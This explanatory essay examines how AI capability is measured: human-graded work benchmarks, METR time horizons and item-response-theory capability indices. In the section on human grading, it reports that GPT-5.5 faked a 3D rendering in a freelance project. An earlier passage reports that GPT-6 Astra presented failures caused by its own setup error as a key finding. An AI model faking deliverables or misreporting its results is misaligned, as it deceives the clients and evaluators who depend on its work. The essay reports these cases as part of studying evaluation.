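In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the best in its comparison. A model could reach that score with perfect patches on about half of the tasks and zeros on the rest, or by clearing the blocking criteria on 70% of the tasks and averaging 70% of the marks on those, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its patches. At least 49.1% of its patches must have cleared the blocking criteria, because no patch can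 score more than 100%.

Cognition's quality checks also help explain why METR's maintainers rejected so much human-written code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally merged, and reviews often exposed unusual cases that the merged code handled badly. In one task, an automated check found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

### The Remote Labor Index

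Unit tests can't check a video or a building design, so the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, relies on human judgment. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

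When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below professional standard and that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as empty folders or videos that ended early. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In the November announcement, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

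Better equipment accounts for part of the rise, at least up to Fable 5's result. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the newer agents could operate graphical programs and had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it.

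The automation rate gives no credit for work that falls just short of acceptable. A model that leaves one visible flaw in every project scores zero, the same as a model that submits empty folders, and its score could rise sharply once it stops making that mistake. A steep rise in the rate shows a steep rise in the number of projects that a client could accept, which is what the index is meant to measure. As with exact match, it doesn't show that the quality of the work improved as steeply.

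### A grade of 65% and no acceptable work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work and reported both kinds of number. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background that a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using the criteria it would apply to its staff.

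The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

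A model that meets an average of 65% of the grading criteria could be doing acceptable work on almost any share of tasks up to 65%. Suppose there are ten tasks with ten criteria each, and work is acceptable only if it meets all ten. A model that meets six or seven criteria on every task, for a total of 65, completes no task acceptably. Another model that meets all ten criteria on six tasks, and a total of five across the other four, also averages 65% but completes six tasks acceptably.

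If a model meets each criterion with the same probability and independently of the others, the share of acceptable tasks follows the formula for exact match on a long answer. With ten criteria, a 65% chance of meeting each one gives 1.3% acceptable tasks, a 90% chance gives 35% and a 99% chance gives 90%. Most of the gain in acceptable tasks therefore comes after the chance on each criterion passes 90%. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar pattern on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

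Criteria also differ in importance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report with that mistake may meet most of the criteria and still be worse than no report, because a reader could believe the false finding. FrontierCode's blocking criteria are meant for such cases.

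Only the threshold matters to someone who wants to hand the task over completely. The average is more useful to someone who plans to finish the job, since a draft that meets most of the criteria may save time. But Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean doing 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier ones, and a person still has to find each mistake before fixing it.

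The finding that no task was done acceptably also depends on which tasks Epoch AI included. Hong and colleagues report that it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A zero on the remaining tasks therefore doesn't measure the share of Epoch AI's work that models can do. The result could also be partly due to chance, since a model that could do acceptable work on a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time.

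### The costs of human grading

An AI judge would be cheaper than a person, but it may share the weaknesses of the models whose work it grades. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 faked a 3D rendering, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. In the November test at Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

People disagree, however, about what work is acceptable. If maintainers accept only 68% of the patches their own projects once merged, no realistic contributor will score close to 100%. The Remote Labor Index probably has a similar ceiling, because a second professional working from the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. A model as good as a typical freelancer would therefore also score below 100%.

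Expert time is expensive, which keeps samples small. OpenAI's review of 138 problems took at least 828 separate readings, and METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. If the 240 freelance projects are treated as a sample of such work, Fable 5.2's 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points either way. That is precise enough to show that it leads the models at 21%, but not to distinguish it from a competitor at 44%.

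Standards can also be unclear or specific to one organization. Epoch AI's criteria describe good work at one research group. METR's maintainers judged old issues by current standards, and METR expects those standards to change as AI writes and reviews more code. A test suite applies a fixed standard, which makes its results easier to repeat, but any mistake in that standard affects every model's results.

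Running more problems through the same tests reduces the noise in a score and leaves the tests' errors untouched. A small human review can measure those errors when they are large, as METR did with four maintainers, and the estimates can then correct the score for a much larger set of problems. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

a = (pass rate − g)/(1 − f − g).

For the invented model with a pass rate of 64%, this is (0.64 − 0.25)/0.65, or 60%, which is the true share of acceptable patches. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of f and g, which need to be rechecked for each new model. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so a correction based on Claude's patches would have overestimated GPT-5's share of acceptable patches.

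## Time horizons and capability indices after benchmarks saturate

Even a perfectly graded test stops distinguishing between models once they pass nearly all of it. Evaluators can write a harder one, but scores on the two tests have no common unit, so nobody can say whether 50% on the new test is better than 90% on the old one. METR addresses this by expressing results as the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take people. Epoch AI instead combines scores from dozens of tests into one index.

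### Task length as a unit of difficulty

The time horizon comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

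p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's predicted success rate on tasks of length t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and a model's chances vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

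### One horizon of 14.5 hours and another of one hour

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. At 80%, the formula becomes h/4^(1/β), so the ratio between the two figures depends only on the slope, β. A ratio of nearly 14 means β is about 0.53. The table shows what other slopes would give for the same 50% horizon.

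| Slope (β) | 98% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 20% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | half a minute | 1 hour | 14.5 hours | 200 hours |
| 1 | 18 minutes | 3.6 hours | 14.5 hours | 58 hours |
| 2 | 2.1 hours | 7.3 hours | 14.5 hours | 29 hours |

A flat curve also makes the 50% horizon hard to estimate precisely. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on tasks of about 14.5 hours were 55% instead of 50%, its horizon would be 46% longer at a slope of 0.53, but only 11% longer at a slope of 2.

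METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 6 to 98 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks and attempts from its data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Too few tasks that models fail

The suite is saturated at the top because it has few long tasks that leading models still fail. METR had already tried to fix this in January by expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and used estimates for the other 26.

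Changing the tasks also changed the results for older models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The leading horizon's doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but doublings per year increased by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

Opus 4.6 saturated even the larger suite a few weeks later. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) used Opus 4.6 to show how much the analysis can affect the time horizon estimate for such a model.

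| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected estimate, March 2026 | 12.0 hours |
| Corrected, with every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Corrected, with publicly available tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Corrected, with an adjustment for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |

The March correction removed a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

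The third row seems paradoxical because giving the model extra successes shortens its 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. METR's fit penalizes errors in the same way as the logarithmic score for forecasts, so a few failures on tasks with a predicted success rate of 99.9% add a large penalty. Flattening the whole curve reduces that penalty, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where few tasks constrain it. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon to nine hours and nearly doubles the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

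The result without the public tasks depends on a few tasks. On four tasks from RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning research problems, Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate. All the alternative estimates are within the original interval, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

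In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR next updated the chart in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented its newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The suite now includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

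Other evaluators have had the same problem with saturated tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra nearly saturated the suite, so the evaluators could only place its 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Once a suite is saturated, evaluators may have to rely on much less evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, but based that judgment mainly on one optimization task and on information from Anthropic.

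### Errors in the human times

The people METR hires to time its tasks differ in speed and start with little knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in their usual job. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates used for tasks without human times are within a factor of four. Some of the longest recorded times will be long by chance, which inflates the horizons of models that succeed on those tasks. Correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by around 30%, but Barry can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

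Other errors make the estimated horizons too short. METR leaves out failed human attempts, although someone giving up after six hours suggests that the task may take longer than that. Kwa (2026) defends this in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

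Errors in the recorded task times affect the trend much less than the individual horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation. However, errors that change with task length can distort the trend. For example, if the fastest people attempted the hardest tasks, METR will have recorded those tasks as too short and underestimated the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data. Most long tasks also lack human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

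### The choice of 50%

Few people would delegate work to a system that fails half the time. Kwa agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean every task shorter than eight hours can be delegated.

Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks in each band were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. A few broken tasks would affect the 50% horizon much less. The half-minute figure for 98% in the earlier table is therefore only what the formula implies, and is weak evidence of how reliable Opus 4.6 is on short tasks.

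METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter logistic curve. Better results on very long tasks can flatten that curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on shorter tasks. A contributor to the discussion of *METR Time Horizons* asked why the two horizons had recently diverged after years of moving together. Measurement may explain part of the gap, since Barry found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

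### The mix of tasks

METR's horizons describe self-contained software and research tasks with clear goals. METR later found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The method may not work at all in some areas. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success rate.

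Even within software, a result may depend on only a few tasks. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 pointed out that leading models' horizons grew from one to four hours during 2025, but the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. A reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that METR can't easily add more because collecting the existing human times took several person-years, and most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained.

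Automatic grading creates a further bias because developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade. Models therefore get the most practice on the kind of task in METR's suite. Kwa thinks this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate performance on real work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

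### Extending the trend

People who share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Such forecasts extend the trend to a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's corrected 12 hours. Models would reach that horizon in early 2028 at the 2019 to 2025 doubling time of about 196 days, in mid-2027 at the rate since 2023, and in January 2027 at the rate since 2024. Starting from 7.2 hours would delay these dates by two to five months, so the assumed rate matters more than the starting horizon.

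A horizon of a month is harder to interpret than one of an hour. Month-long jobs usually involve colleagues and feedback, but when Kwa wrote, none of the tasks in METR's suite did. It is unclear, then, whether a model with a one-month horizon could work alone for a month or would need the guidance an employee gets. Forecasts also depend on whether horizons double faster over time. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about this moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

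So far, simple extrapolation has mostly been too cautious. The original trend predicted a one-month horizon in 2030. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that mid-January forecasts for 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. The evaluators who tested Astra without written reasoning had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028, but Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

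### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for comparing people who have taken different exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance p of success on an item depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. An advantage of one unit raises it to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program looks for the values that make the whole table of successes and failures most probable. A common extension multiplies the gap by a separate slope for each item, called its discrimination.

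The time horizon has the same form. Rearranging METR's curve gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t),

so a model's ability is the logarithm of its horizon and a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time. METR fixes the difficulties before any model attempts the tasks, whereas item response theory usually estimates them from the results.

METR also gives each model its own slope, so two models' curves can cross and their ranking can differ between the 50% and 80% horizons. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 11 minutes, while a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Barry found that a single slope for all models gave the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit. With a single slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds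 no information about which model is better.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty generally rose in line with the logarithm of human time, but it barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

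Nguyen and Fithian found that allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions on all 12 of their measures, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The strongest models' results hardly changed. They also found that each model's ability, without any conversion into human time, follows METR's published horizons almost exactly once both are on the same scale. METR's graph may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond the range of the current tasks.

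The theory also explains why saturation makes estimates so imprecise. *A benchmark is a sensor* discusses the item information curve, which shows how precisely an item measures ability at each level. An item with slope a and success rate p provides information of a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50% and about 13 times smaller at 98%. An evaluator would therefore need about 13 times as many questions at 98% to measure ability as precisely as at 50%.

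### Joining old and new benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, treating each one as if it were a single exam question with its own difficulty and slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, and the index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

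1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Models that have taken more than one benchmark link the scale together, as an invented example shows.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 73% |

If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Model Y is two units above Model X on the old benchmark, and Model Z is two units above Y on the new one. Z is therefore four units above X, although the two share no test. The method predicts that Z would score 98% on the old benchmark and X about 5% on the new one.

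The answer depends on the slopes. If the new benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put Z four units above Y and six above X. Determining the slope requires at least two shared models, and more if the scores are noisy, because many combinations of slope and difficulty would fit a single model's score.

Real slopes vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are equally difficult. But to go from an expected 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates similar models more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner.

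Epoch AI includes a model in its capability index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common range. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. Those two values are arbitrary, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than one that scores 150.

The method assumes that a single number describes each model's capability and that a benchmark is equally hard for every model of the same capability. Contamination violates the second assumption. If newer models have seen an old benchmark's questions in training, the benchmark is easier for them, and the index will overstate their capability. Including scores from uncontaminated benchmarks reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

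### When a general factor measures size

Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that combining many benchmarks should reduce the effect of errors in any one of them. But it won't remove an influence that all the benchmarks share, and Kearns identifies model size as one.

Social scientists study human abilities with latent factor models, which look for a few hidden abilities that explain why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. This method tends to find one dominant factor when applied to language models. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the factor mostly reflects the number of parameters. Tests of children aged 6 to 16 would have the same problem. Older children read better and run faster, so a single factor would explain much of both results but mostly measure age.

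Computer scientists have used a different method, which condenses benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict other scores. Kearns argues that this method has the same weakness and also treats random errors in the scores as ability. The thesis therefore proposes a three-layer model in which size influences several separate capabilities, and these influence benchmark scores. The model also allows for measurement error.

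Kearns fitted this structured capabilities model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models. The structured model removed the dominant factor and did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalize complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the computer scientists' method. These results are good evidence that a strong general factor can appear without a single underlying ability. The model would be difficult to apply to the strongest systems because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

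### Is one scale enough?

A capability index is most trustworthy when the gap between two models is large. Where one model is expected to score 50%, the formula gives a model 20 points higher an expected score of 83% on WeirdML and 98.5% on ARC-AGI. A different choice of benchmarks would be unlikely to reverse a gap that large. A model two points higher has an expected score of only 54% on WeirdML and 60% on ARC-AGI.

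Claims about the speed of progress require a scale on which one point always represents the same improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. A reliable ranking is not enough. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has this property. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is an example of the problem.

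Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and cites a similar doubling on the Epoch index. If points near the top of the index represent smaller improvements than points lower down, the true acceleration is smaller than the index shows. This is less likely when different measures agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

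Models with similar index scores are the hardest to rank on a single scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra holds the record of 170 on a separate index of mathematics benchmarks, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on one for software engineering. If the models differed in only one ability, the more capable model would have the higher expected score on every benchmark, and the other could lead only by chance. If they have different strengths, the overall ranking depends on how many mathematics and software benchmarks the index contains.

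One response is to score models on several scales. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both. Using more scales describes a model better but requires more data and no longer produces a single ranking. Someone choosing between similar models still has to test them on the intended work. Hong reported that even the two models at the top of the Epoch index fell short of the employee standard in the test of Epoch AI's own work.
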